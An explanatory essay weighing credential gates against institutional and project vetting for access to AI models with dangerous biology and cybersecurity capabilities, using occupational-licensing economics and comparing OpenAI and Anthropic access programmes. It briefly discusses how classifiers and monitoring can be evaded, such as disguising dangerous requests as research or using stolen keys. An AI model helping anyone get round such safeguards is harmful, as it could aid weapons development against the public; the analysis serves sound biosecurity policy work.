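# Should access to dangerous AI capabilities depend on professional credentials? The evidence from occupational licensing

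## What a credential is, and what it could gate

Some AI models can help with biology that leads to medicines but could also lead to a weapon. Their developers block much of that help for ordinary users and restore it for people they have approved. Such a scheme is a vetted access programme, whatever the developer checks before approving someone. The developer could check for a credential, which is evidence from a third party that a person has a qualification, a licence or a post. A credential gate is a rule that opens a restricted capability only to people who hold a stated credential. US states have used occupational licences as similar gates since the late nineteenth century, so there is a long record to compare with.

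### Two people, one question

Suppose a virologist who works on gene therapy asks an AI model how a genetic change would affect the way a virus's outer shell assembles. The question is routine for a virologist in this field, because some gene therapies are delivered inside a viral shell. Now suppose someone with an anonymous account asks the same question. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that models of this class predicted shell assembly better than specialised protein models did, and that the same skill could help a malicious user design a dangerous virus.

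Knowledge like this is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two older examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. How much danger a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. If the anonymous user could have found an equally good answer with a search engine, withholding the model's answer achieves little. Anthropic assessed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

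Companies therefore run safeguard classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block the ones that look too dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifier on Fable 5 checks every request, along with any files and search results the model takes in. When the classifier flags something, a less capable model normally answers instead and the user sees a notice.

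A classifier's only input is text. The virologist and the anonymous user have sent the same text, so it gets the same score, and the company can only answer both or block both. The virologist could add a line about their employer, but the anonymous user could type the same line. A long conversation or an uploaded lab protocol gives the classifier more evidence, which helps it detect careless people with dangerous aims. It helps less against careful ones, who know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

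Any setting of the classifier will sometimes miss a dangerous request or stop a harmless one, which is a false block. At launch, Anthropic accepted many false blocks. The classifier caught almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably benign. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This helped students, clinicians and people with questions about lab results or symptoms. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said the stronger model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Better classifiers can further reduce false blocks, but they can't do much where a benign request and a dangerous one use the same words.

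A company can treat the two people differently without building a new model, because the classifier is a separate program that can be relaxed for some accounts. Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everybody and had all the classifiers on, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. By the time of its *Claude Mythos 5.2* release later in 2026, life-science researchers could apply for advanced access, which meant someone had to decide which applications to approve.

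### What a gate can check

Four kinds of check are easy to run together.

| Check | What the company wants to establish | Typical evidence | Who could pass and still be dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The applicant is the real person they say they are | Passport, live photograph | Anyone willing to use their own name |
| Affiliation | The applicant belongs to a known organisation | Work email, employer's confirmation | An employee with a private project |
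| Qualification | The applicant has the training | Degree, certificate, licence | A trained person who means harm |
| Purpose | The work itself is legitimate | Project description, safety committee's approval | Someone with a good cover story |

Establishing who someone is online is usually called identity proofing. It matters mostly because nobody can look up a criminal record or ban a repeat offender without knowing who the person is. A medical licence shows that a doctor is qualified, and the public register behind it ties that qualification to a name, but the licence doesn't show what the doctor intends to do with a virus.

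The value of a check depends on the share of honest applicants who can pass it, *a*, and the share of malicious ones who can, *b*. Passing multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by *b*/*a*. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones can show a doctorate. Requiring one would cut those odds to a quarter of what they were, and would turn away one honest applicant in five. If malicious applicants could show a doctorate as often as honest ones, the rule would turn people away without making those it admits any safer on average.

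### Registration, certification and licensing

Credentials also differ in their legal force. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman described three levels of control over who may do a job.

Registration means entry on an official list. There is no test of competence, and anyone willing to give a name can do the activity. Friedman's example is the taxi driver who must display a number in the cab, so that a passenger who is robbed only has to remember the number to identify the driver. He also mentions registering shops that sell firearms, so that after a shooting the police can find out who had access to guns.

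Certification gives people a protected title that shows competence, but people without the title may still do the work. When Friedman was writing, anybody in most US states could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put "CPA" (certified public accountant) after their names.

An occupational licence is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. In medicine, the standard example, someone who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail. Friedman thought regulation became harder to justify as it moved from registration to certification to licensing, and he wanted to abolish licensing even for doctors.

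A credential gate on an AI model doesn't fit neatly into registration, certification or licensing. A doctorate normally works as certification, because employers take it as a sign of ability but no law stops a person without one from doing biology. If a company refuses its strongest biology help to everyone without a doctorate, the doctorate works more like a licence for that help. It is a weak licence, because the person turned away commits no offence by doing the work with other tools. A gate that only confirmed identity and logged who asked for what would be registration, much like Friedman's example of firearms shops.

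### Why a minimum standard can help or hurt

The usual economic argument for licences starts with buyers who can't judge what they are buying. *The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem using used cars. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality then drops, the price drops with it, and more of the better cars leave the market.

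In Akerlof's numerical example, buyers' uncertainty about quality stops all trade. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth at most ¾*p* to a buyer, so nothing sells. Akerlof lists the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that reduce this kind of uncertainty.

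Suppose we add a minimum standard to his example, and an inspector who can measure quality bans every car below 0.5. At a price of 1.5, the cars on offer range in quality from 0.5 to 1.5. Their average quality is 1, which is worth 1.5 to a buyer, so they sell. If the inspector raises the minimum to two-thirds, every car above it can sell, if buyers have enough money. Raising it further only bans cars that people would have been glad to buy.

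Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) generalized the argument. The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the model for physicians. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and better physicians have better alternatives, so it takes a higher fee to keep them in practice. If *q* is the quality of the best physician who stays, then with no standard the number of physicians is proportional to *q* and their average quality is *q*/2. A minimum standard *L* raises the average to (*q* + *L*)/2 and, for the same *q*, cuts the number to *q* − *L*. Patients gain from the higher average quality and lose from the scarcity. In Leland's analysis, a low standard is always better than none when patients can't judge quality at all, but a high one can do more harm than good. Standards do the most good where patients care a great deal about quality, demand hardly falls as fees rise, and good quality costs little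 to supply, though even then certification would probably do better.

Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that the "always" fails if better practitioners have lower opportunity costs instead of higher ones. He concluded that a lemons problem alone cannot justify a licence. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* presents a later model in which introducing a minimum standard makes people worse off overall because it reduces the supply of skill.

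Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because scarcity raises the incomes of existing members. When insiders use an entry rule to keep competitors out, it is called incumbent capture, and Friedman thought it close to unavoidable. He also saw people finding ways around the rule, and traced the rise of osteopathy and chiropractic partly to the limits on entry to medicine. This is displacement, in which people shut out by a gate turn to an unregulated substitute. In AI, they could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their makers cannot control who uses them.

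### Clients and strangers

These models all describe a client who hires someone and can't judge the work. An access gate protects strangers who will never deal with the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains both kinds of protection. It protects clients by requiring a business that uses the company's models to give an individual medical or legal advice to have a qualified person review the advice first, and that person must hold a licence where the law requires one. For dual-use work, the policy protects strangers through real-time safeguards, which approved professionals can have adjusted.

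AI access also differs from Akerlof's car market in who has the hidden information. His car seller knows something the buyer doesn't, whereas an AI company's customers know what they intend and the company doesn't. Akerlof's remarks on health insurance fit better. People know more about their own health than an insurer does, so the keenest applicants tend to be the worst risks, and he quotes a textbook on how insurers take extra care with people who apply unprompted. Group policies sold through employers reduce this problem, because people generally need to be healthy to hold a job. An AI company that accepts a university's word for its staff is making a similar but riskier bet, because universities hire for ability and learn much less about intent.

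A competence standard does little to stop people who mean harm. In Leland's model, the practitioners worth excluding are those of the lowest quality, so a minimum standard removes them. But a skilled person who means harm ranks near the top, passes the exam, and is more dangerous because of that skill. No examiner can measure intent the way the inspector measured cars. Legislatures have tried to screen for it with loyalty oaths, which presumably stopped only subversives who were unwilling to lie. Friedman, quoting Walter Gellhorn's survey of licensing, describes a 1952 Texas law that made would-be pharmacists swear they were not Communists, and a Washington state rule that kept veterinarians from treating a sick cow until they had signed a similar oath.

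The comparison holds up much better for accidents, because training does make a laboratory escape less likely. Friedman saw no reason for the state to step in when a bad doctor harms only the patient, but he accepted that a doctor who starts an epidemic harms people who never agreed to the treatment, and that this is a real argument for licensing. His preferred alternatives are also weaker in that case. He thought certification met nearly every argument for a licence, since an informed client can choose an uncertified practitioner and live with the result, but a stranger who catches the disease has made no such choice. Letting anyone practise and making them pay for the damage doesn't help much either when the damage could be a pandemic. So the case for some kind of gate may well be stronger in biology than in barbering, even if a professional licence turns out to be the wrong thing to check.

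### Which biologists hold a licence

Most research biologists don't have a professional licence. Physicians need one in every US state, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Veterinarians need one too, and some states license the staff who run clinical laboratory tests. But *Medical Scientists* (2025), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that medical scientists typically need no licence or certification unless they also treat patients. Microbiologists, among whom the bureau counts virologists, typically need a bachelor's degree. The bureau's *Microbiologists* (2025) says that certification is typically not required, though some employers prefer it.

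Survey figures are consistent with this. In the bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technical staff held a licence. In life, physical and social science occupations, 21.6% did, the same share as for US workers as a whole, and that group includes psychologists, many of whom need a licence to see patients. A gate that required a professional licence would admit a dermatologist and a small-animal vet but would probably turn away the virologist with the question about viral shells. So for research biologists, "credential" has to mean a degree, a post or a facility's approval.

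The United States already controls access to dangerous pathogens along these lines. Under its Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can hold any of the listed germs and toxins. The laboratory then identifies each person who has a legitimate need for access, which establishes the person's affiliation and purpose. According to the program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, the FBI checks that person's records for any of the legal bars to access. The laboratory may not allow access until the government has approved the person, and the program's *FAQ* defines access broadly, as having the material or being able to get hold of it at any time. Neither the laboratory's nomination nor the FBI's check depends on a professional licence.

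## The case for requiring professional credentials

Several biosecurity researchers argued in 2026 that only recognised scientists should have access to the most dangerous biological AI. None of them proposed using a professional licence to decide who qualifies, which is unsurprising since so few research biologists hold one. The best case for requiring credentials therefore has to draw on proposals that don't go quite that far.

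### The nearest proposals

Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI-enabled bioweapons from the research organisation RAND, favours tiered access that would let "legitimate scientists" use the biological datasets most open to misuse (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Jaime Yassif of NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants only responsible researchers to have the most powerful biological models. Both proposals require someone to decide who counts as legitimate or responsible.

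*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, gives a more detailed answer. It sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels, and its example of a medium-risk tool is a model that designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy. To use the model on the developer's servers, a person would need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To download the whole model, they would also need stronger proof of identity and evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conferences. The virologist with the question about viral shells could pass all of these checks without a licence, which the framework doesn't require even at the highest risk level.

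Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, come closest to proposing a licence. They adapt the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Most of their scheme relies on research institutions to vouch for their own staff. For the riskiest models, they suggest that the US government could also vet individual researchers, perhaps through the Department of Energy or the Centers for Disease Control, while institutions remain the main evaluators. They consider government vetting the most rigorous of their options and the hardest to implement. If government approval were compulsory, it would be close to an occupational licence for using a particular model.

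Their proposal covers specialised tools for designing proteins and genomes. They contrast these with general-purpose language models, which much of the population can use legitimately. Their reasoning applies to a model like Fable 5 only for the biology that its classifiers block.

Five arguments for a credential either appear in these proposals or follow from them, and some are much better than others.

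### Consent and training

The basic argument for restricting access is that the people a pandemic would harm never agreed to the risk. Feldman and colleagues add that a restriction would deprive outsiders of little. They see little reason for someone who has no institution and does no cutting-edge research to have unsupervised access to tools that could design a pandemic agent, just as such a person shouldn't work unsupervised with live pathogens.

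The argument from consent supports restricting access in some way, but it gives no reason to check people's credentials instead of their identities or projects. It also counts against restrictions, because strangers who would benefit from a new vaccine haven't agreed to slower research either, and Owens notes that restricting public tools and data could slow science down. So the argument can't settle much until we know how much danger a particular restriction would remove.

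The second argument is that training filters out impulsive and unskilled attackers. A doctorate takes years, and few people who decide on an attack impulsively would spend that long preparing for it. Age alone would exclude many. In 2024 almost a third of terrorism suspects in the EU were under 20, and the youngest was 12, according to the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026). Lone actors and small cells also carried out most of the recent attacks, and people working alone can't easily recruit a virologist. Probably very few of these suspects had any interest in biology, so the figures show what sort of person a training requirement would exclude but not how many biological attacks it would prevent.

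The value of a credential requirement depends on how much the AI model helps people without training. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model, of whom 90 have no training and 10 do. If a trained person is ten times as likely to succeed, the untrained people account for about 47% of the expected successes, and a requirement that kept all of them out would prevent that share. If the model is so good that training no longer matters, they account for 90%. The case for requiring credentials therefore gets stronger as models get better at replacing training. But a model could also widen the gap by giving experts abilities that novices can't use, and then the requirement would prevent a smaller share.

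The years of training behind a credential deter only people who would undertake them in order to attack. A microbiologist who becomes violent at 45 earned the doctorate decades earlier, for ordinary reasons, and already qualifies for access.

### Rules and records

Without a public standard, a company can admit or refuse whomever it likes. Feldman and colleagues deliberately let whoever runs the model decide the criteria for trusting an institution, how long a review may take and how appeals work. Carter and Butchello want transparent criteria that platforms apply consistently, but accept that decisions will depend on the good faith of the people making them. A credential requirement would narrow that discretion. If the published rule were "a doctorate in a life science and a current research post", a rejected applicant could show that they met it. A company would also find it harder to favour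 its business partners or shut out a rival's staff.

This only works if the company must admit everyone who qualifies. If the credential is just a minimum, the company can still refuse people who meet it, and the applicant is no better off. A legislature or regulator would presumably have to impose a binding duty, and there is some support for moving in that direction. Maximilian Sprang of University Medical Center Mainz and colleagues have called for identity verification and more binding rules for providers, according to *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026), a notice from the German science news service idw.

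A fixed rule also has a drawback. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at well-resourced, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human to assess each applicant's evidence. But flexible criteria bring back discretion, and it is hard for a company to bind itself to a rule while letting a reviewer make exceptions for a good scientist at an obscure institute.

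Traceability is a weaker argument for credentials than it looks. Feldman and colleagues want misuse to be traceable to both the user and the institution that vouched for them, and they expect people who know this to behave better. But tracing depends mostly on knowing who the user is, which simple registration would establish without testing competence, as in Friedman's example of taxi drivers.

A professional register can show a person's history, such as a past suspension by a medical board. It can also help investigators find the person's employer and colleagues. None of this helps if someone else was using the account. A name in a log may also come too late, because the disease has already spread by the time investigators connect an outbreak to a person, if they ever do.

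### A career to lose

The remaining argument is about deterrence. A credentialed scientist has income, standing and perhaps a lifetime's work to lose, while an anonymous user can open another account. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *V* the value that the holder places on the credential, and *G* the holder's gain from misuse. The threat of losing the credential deters the holder when

*p* × *V* > *G*.

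Suppose a scientist's remaining career is worth $2 million more than the next-best job, and the chance of detecting misconduct is 5%. The expected loss is $100,000. That should easily stop the scientist from lending the account to an acquaintance for a few hundred dollars, or from skipping a safety review to save a week. It may also stop some people from selling access for a good deal more. The argument is sound for these risks, which are real.

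The deterrent fails for someone who accepts that they will die in the attack or spend life in prison. *V* is what the credential is worth to its holder, and such a person gives no weight to a future career. *V* is therefore zero, and so is *p* × *V*, even if detection is certain. Criminal punishment, which could be added to the left-hand side as a further loss, has the same weakness. The deterrent also weakens when a scientist nears retirement or learns that dismissal is coming, because *V* shrinks while the scientist's skill stays the same.

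Better monitoring can still stop a credentialed user if the company notices the misuse and cuts off access in time. But it would stop an uncredentialed user in the same way, so this protection doesn't depend on the credential.

The threat to a user's career also depends on who can take the credential away. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, the main penalty is loss of access. They propose that companies share lists of banned users so that a banned person can't simply move to another provider. These lists would make a ban considerably more serious, but the banned person would still have a doctorate and possibly a job. Their whole career would be at stake only if an employer or licensing board heard about the misuse and acted on it. Boards can suspend a doctor or a vet, but universities rarely withdraw a doctorate over something its holder did years later. The threat is therefore clearest for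 licensed clinicians, who are mostly not the people asking for help with advanced virology.

### Europe's rules on explosives precursors

Governments already reserve some dangerous things for professionals. For example, only certain clinicians may prescribe controlled drugs. The closest working precedent for AI is probably the law on explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home. As with dual-use biology, nearly everyone who wants access is harmless, but a few could kill strangers.

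*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* bans members of the public from buying, possessing or using certain explosives precursors above set concentrations. A member state may license individuals to have some of them up to a higher limit. The licensing authority must consider the applicant's need, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years, and applicants can appeal against a refusal, a right that AI companies' access programmes do not have to offer.

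Professional users don't need this licence, and the law defines them loosely. They include anyone with a demonstrable need for the chemical in connection with their trade, business or profession, even a part-time farmer with a small plot, and they don't have to pass a test of competence. A chemist with a doctorate who wants the same substance for a hobby counts as a member of the public. The exemption therefore depends on purpose and line of work, and a qualification isn't enough to earn it.

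A chemical seller must check a customer's claim to be a professional. The customer has to prove the identity of its representative and state its trade, company details and intended use. The seller then assesses whether that use fits the trade, and may refuse the sale if there are reasonable grounds for doubt. The seller does not have to repeat the check for a year unless the customer's orders change significantly. Sellers must keep the information for 18 months. They must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours, whether or not the customer is a professional. An AI company could copy most of this. For example, it could look for requests that do not fit a user's stated work, such as a request for help with a dangerous virus from someone who signed up to study plant enzymes.

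The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) evaluated an earlier version of the EU's rules on explosives precursors, which had applied since September 2014 and let each country choose between a ban, licences and registration. The Commission found that the rules had achieved some results but that people could still obtain precursors and misuse them. The causes it identified included patchy enforcement, low awareness among sellers and differences between national systems. Deaths from terrorist attacks with explosives rose sharply in 2015 and 2016. This rise is weak evidence about the rules' effect, because a handful of large attacks can dominate a year's total and nobody can count the attackers who gave up. The Commission withheld details of individual attacks for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether attackers posed as professionals or found a careless shop.

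The stricter 2019 rules have applied since February 2021, but national systems still differ. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists at least eight countries with licensing systems, and most of the others had a ban. The Commission was still evaluating the rules in 2025. In its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, it reported that terrorists remained interested in homemade explosives and that a review of the regulation was under way. The agenda also cites a recent evaluation of the EU's fireworks rules, which found that unauthorised people could widely obtain high-risk fireworks intended for professionals. This suggests that a "professionals only" rule needs active enforcement.

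Defenders of credential gates can fairly reply that AI is easier to control than precursor chemicals. Many shops sell these chemicals, and shampoo and nail polish remover contain them in weak concentrations. Only a few companies host the strongest AI models, and they can log every request. But a bottle of chemicals can be used only once, while an approved user can copy a model's answer and pass it to anyone.

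### What would have to be true

Edward You, who represented the FBI when the US government wrote its 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had to work out what people were ordering and with what intent. It did much less on intent. A credential gate uses training and status as a stand-in for intent, and whether they are a good enough stand-in depends on the answers to these questions:

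- How much of the danger that a biology model adds comes from people who couldn't get the credential?
- Are people who hold the credential less likely to misuse the model than other applicants who have proved their identity?
- Would a company detect misuse by a qualified user soon enough to stop it?
- Would employers and licensing boards hear about the misuse, and would they punish it?
- How cheaply could someone without the credential borrow, buy or fake one?
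- Could the people whom the gate turns away get similar help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model?
- How many honest researchers lack the credential, and what would they have done with the access?

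## The case for vetting institutions and projects instead

When AI companies relax their biology safeguards, they mostly do it for organisations. The case for vetting institutions is that an AI company should approve an organisation with a stated purpose, then hold it responsible for the people it gives access to. A degree shows what a scientist had learned by graduation, but an employer sees the scientist's current work and can cut off access the same day.

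Credentials still matter under this approach. A university post is a credential in the sense used here, and staff get access because they hold one. But the university applies for access, describes the work and is responsible for what its staff do. If the virologist who asked about viral shells leaves for another employer, the virologist loses access and the university keeps it.

Before Anthropic had a formal programme for biologists, it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers. It checked whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. None of these checks concerned a user's training.

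### What an organisation adds

Feldman and colleagues point out that research institutions already vet their scientists when they hire and train them, and again when they review the safety and ethics of projects. An AI company could rely on that work instead of repeating it.

In the United States, much of the reviewing is compulsory. According to the University of Vermont, guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) require each institution to have a biosafety committee, which has authority to approve projects that use recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or built). Biosafety staff then check the laboratory work. According to the University of Alabama's *Project Registration*, the university's biosafety officer makes random inspections every year and investigates accidents and near misses. The lead researcher has to respond to any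 corrections the inspector requests, and the committee sees the results. An AI company that has only a transcript of a conversation can't do any of this.

However, a biosafety committee may never hear about the AI use that worries the company most. The NIH guidelines cover work with actual molecules, so they don't apply to a scientist who is only designing a viral shell on a computer. The committee would review that design work only if the institution decided to extend its reviews to cover it.

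An organisation's records also help. An AI company can log the requests made from an account, while the employer knows who was at work that day, what they ordered and which project they were assigned to. Feldman and colleagues argue that companies have to monitor use as well as check identities, because identity checks alone will miss someone who drifts into misuse.

An organisation also has assets, so a court can make it pay for damage. This liability gives a company a good reason to stop its staff from sharing passwords, but only a weak incentive to prevent a pandemic. Suppose that poor supervision at one customer creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, and a customer that had to pay for all of it would have good reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars on prevention. But a company worth $50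 million can't lose more than $50 million. Its expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the threat of a lawsuit justifies spending only about that much.

The threat of losing access may do more to prevent misuse. If one employee's misuse would make 200 colleagues lose a tool they rely on every day, both the organisation and the colleagues have a reason to watch that employee. Nobody has the same reason to watch an individual account holder.

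### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* came first. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers their governance, their biosafety and security controls, and what they intend to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation.

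In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which it offers to organisations that need its most capable biology models for frontier research. Rosalind Biodefense, which is for defensive work, followed in May.

OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers its mainline models, are much more detailed. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the aim as distinguishing credible, well-governed users from people without a legitimate scientific need. If the virologist's employer, a gene therapy company, applies, OpenAI must be able to verify the identity of the person who submits the form, their position in the company and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission. A gene therapy company that wants help with viral shells easily meets this requirement, but a property developer should not. OpenAI can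 ask for more documents before it approves an application and at any time afterwards.

The gene therapy company must then warrant that its answers are true and tell OpenAI about any material change. Giving a false answer or failing to update one is a breach of contract. The company may use the models only for the research described in its application. The permitted purposes are broad, ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching and investors' checks on life-science firms.

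The company also makes promises about its own staff. OpenAI's checklist includes policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel. It also includes basic controls on insider risk, such as regular access reviews, separation of duties for people with special privileges, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must be responsible for handling insider threats and must actively oversee how staff use the programme. The company must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorised access or any other breach of the terms.

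These promises address a real danger, since trusted insiders have done serious harm before. But OpenAI largely takes the applicant's word for them. A biosafety officer can check in person whether a laboratory's freezer is locked, whereas OpenAI relies on the customer to confirm, by ticking a box, that it reviews its access list.

The 24-hour rule also works only if the customer notices the misuse and is willing to report it. A customer that reports may lose its access, so it has some incentive not to disclose a minor incident. An AI company could reduce this incentive by treating prompt reports leniently and concealment harshly. OpenAI's contract makes concealment a breach but doesn't promise leniency to customers that report misuse.

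Finally, the customer must pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees if someone uses the approved access in breach of the terms and an outsider sues OpenAI as a result. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this. The indemnity gives customers a reason to supervise their staff, but it mainly protects OpenAI. A person who caught the disease would still have to trace it to the user and win in court. The indemnity could even make OpenAI less careful about whom it approves, because the customer bears some of the cost of a bad decision. OpenAI also can't recover more than the customer's assets and insurance will cover.

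OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting an update, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme. This lets OpenAI act quickly in an emergency, but leaves a laboratory halfway through a project with little protection if OpenAI makes a mistake.

### Anthropic's programme for biologists

Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026, along with the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that biologists in the programme get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay on.

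Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the programme and enrol its first participants. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access in the US and abroad. A foreign university with excellent biosafety would therefore have had to wait, however qualified its scientists were.

The programme has a standard authorisation and a high-risk one. Universities have long had to decide how much work a single approval should cover. Oregon State University (2026) lets researchers register biosafety work either as a project, typically one grant or one distinct study, or as a program of several related projects. New work within a program's scope is approved in advance. A program registration requires more detail at the start, but researchers don't have to submit each new study during its three-year term.

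An AI company faces the same choice. If it approves "gene therapy research" as a whole, the virologist can follow a new idea without waiting for a reviewer, but could also drift towards changes that would make a virus more dangerous. If it approves each study separately, reviewers can see that drift, but they have far more applications to read and scientists have to wait. The company should probably compromise by approving ordinary research broadly and requiring separate project approval for the few topics where research could do the most damage. A project description also helps with monitoring, because the company can compare the virologist's requests with it.

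Monitoring becomes more important once a company stops blocking requests in real time. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. That should be long enough to notice a sudden run of strange requests, but a slow project that lasts longer than 30 days could go unnoticed unless an automated check flags it early. Monitoring is a poor substitute for blocking the worst requests, because an investigator who finds a dangerous answer a week later can close the account but can't take the answer back.

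Some customers don't want an AI company to hold their data. Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would store prompts and answers on infrastructure that the customer controls and run automated checks on them there. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review. This seems reasonable for a large drug company with a compliance department, but it is much less reassuring if the customer itself is misusing the model.

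### Access for cybersecurity

Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it wants for its security work programme. In October 2026 it replaced a single level of access with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming that a software flaw is real. Both individuals and organisations can apply. An individual must prove their identity and describe their security work. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and attest to basic account security.

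Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. It allows up to 75 users, all of whom must be on the team named in the application. The organisation must attest to background checks and stronger security controls. A company's internal team must also provide evidence of a working security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In addition, it must either show that it has staff with certifications in offensive security or provide public evidence of the team's work or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed.

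Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

Personal certifications matter most when a firm has little else to show. An established testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw, membership of a recognised industry body or an accreditation in the firm's own name. A smaller firm without any of these needs at least two testers with offensive security certifications, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work. Here personal credentials help outsiders qualify, whereas critics of licensing usually complain that credentials exclude them.

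Some reasons to refuse access concern the organisation rather than anyone's skill. When the tiers launched, Anthropic said it would consider an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It also said it would be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An institutional review can reveal these risks where a tester's personal certificate can't, though it may exclude honest firms because of their location or clients.

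Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service. In a managed service, clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Biology could use a similar rule for contract laboratories, which do research for other companies and may know little about why a customer wants it.

Anthropic has adjusted the programme since launch, when it aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It later set targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand was causing longer delays. It also began accepting some products built for defensive work. From 15 December 2026 it will require stronger login protection for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived keys, which let software use an account and could let someone who steals one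 bypass the vetting.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, a blogger who enrolled in it and then applied to Anthropic's programme, found the two similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who applies | What the company checks | What approval unlocks | What gets monitored | How access ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
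| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Governance, biosafety, security, intended use | More detailed dual-use answers | OpenAI watches for abuse | Not specified |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, purpose, promised internal controls | Mainline models for the approved research | Customer oversees use and reports misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI can suspend or end it at its discretion |
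| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification | Life scientists | Vetting developed with the US government | Mythos, with biology safeguards set for professional research | 30 days of data by default | Not specified at launch |
| Anthropic: Defense Access (cyber) | Organisations and individuals | Identity, type of work, account security | Defensive security work | Retained data, with human review of automated flags | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it |
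| Anthropic: Red Team Access (cyber) | Organisations | As for Defense, plus track record and background checks | Authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems | As for Defense | As for Defense |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access (cyber) | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | As for Defense | As for Defense |

OpenAI doesn't list a personal licence or degree among its requirements for Trusted Access for Biology Research, and Anthropic doesn't list one for any of its cyber tiers. Neither company mentions one in announcing its other biology programmes. The security certifications are the closest thing to a required credential, but most applicants can offer other evidence instead. A company may still give weight to an applicant's doctorate when judging whether a project is credible, but a doctorate alone doesn't qualify an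 applicant for access.

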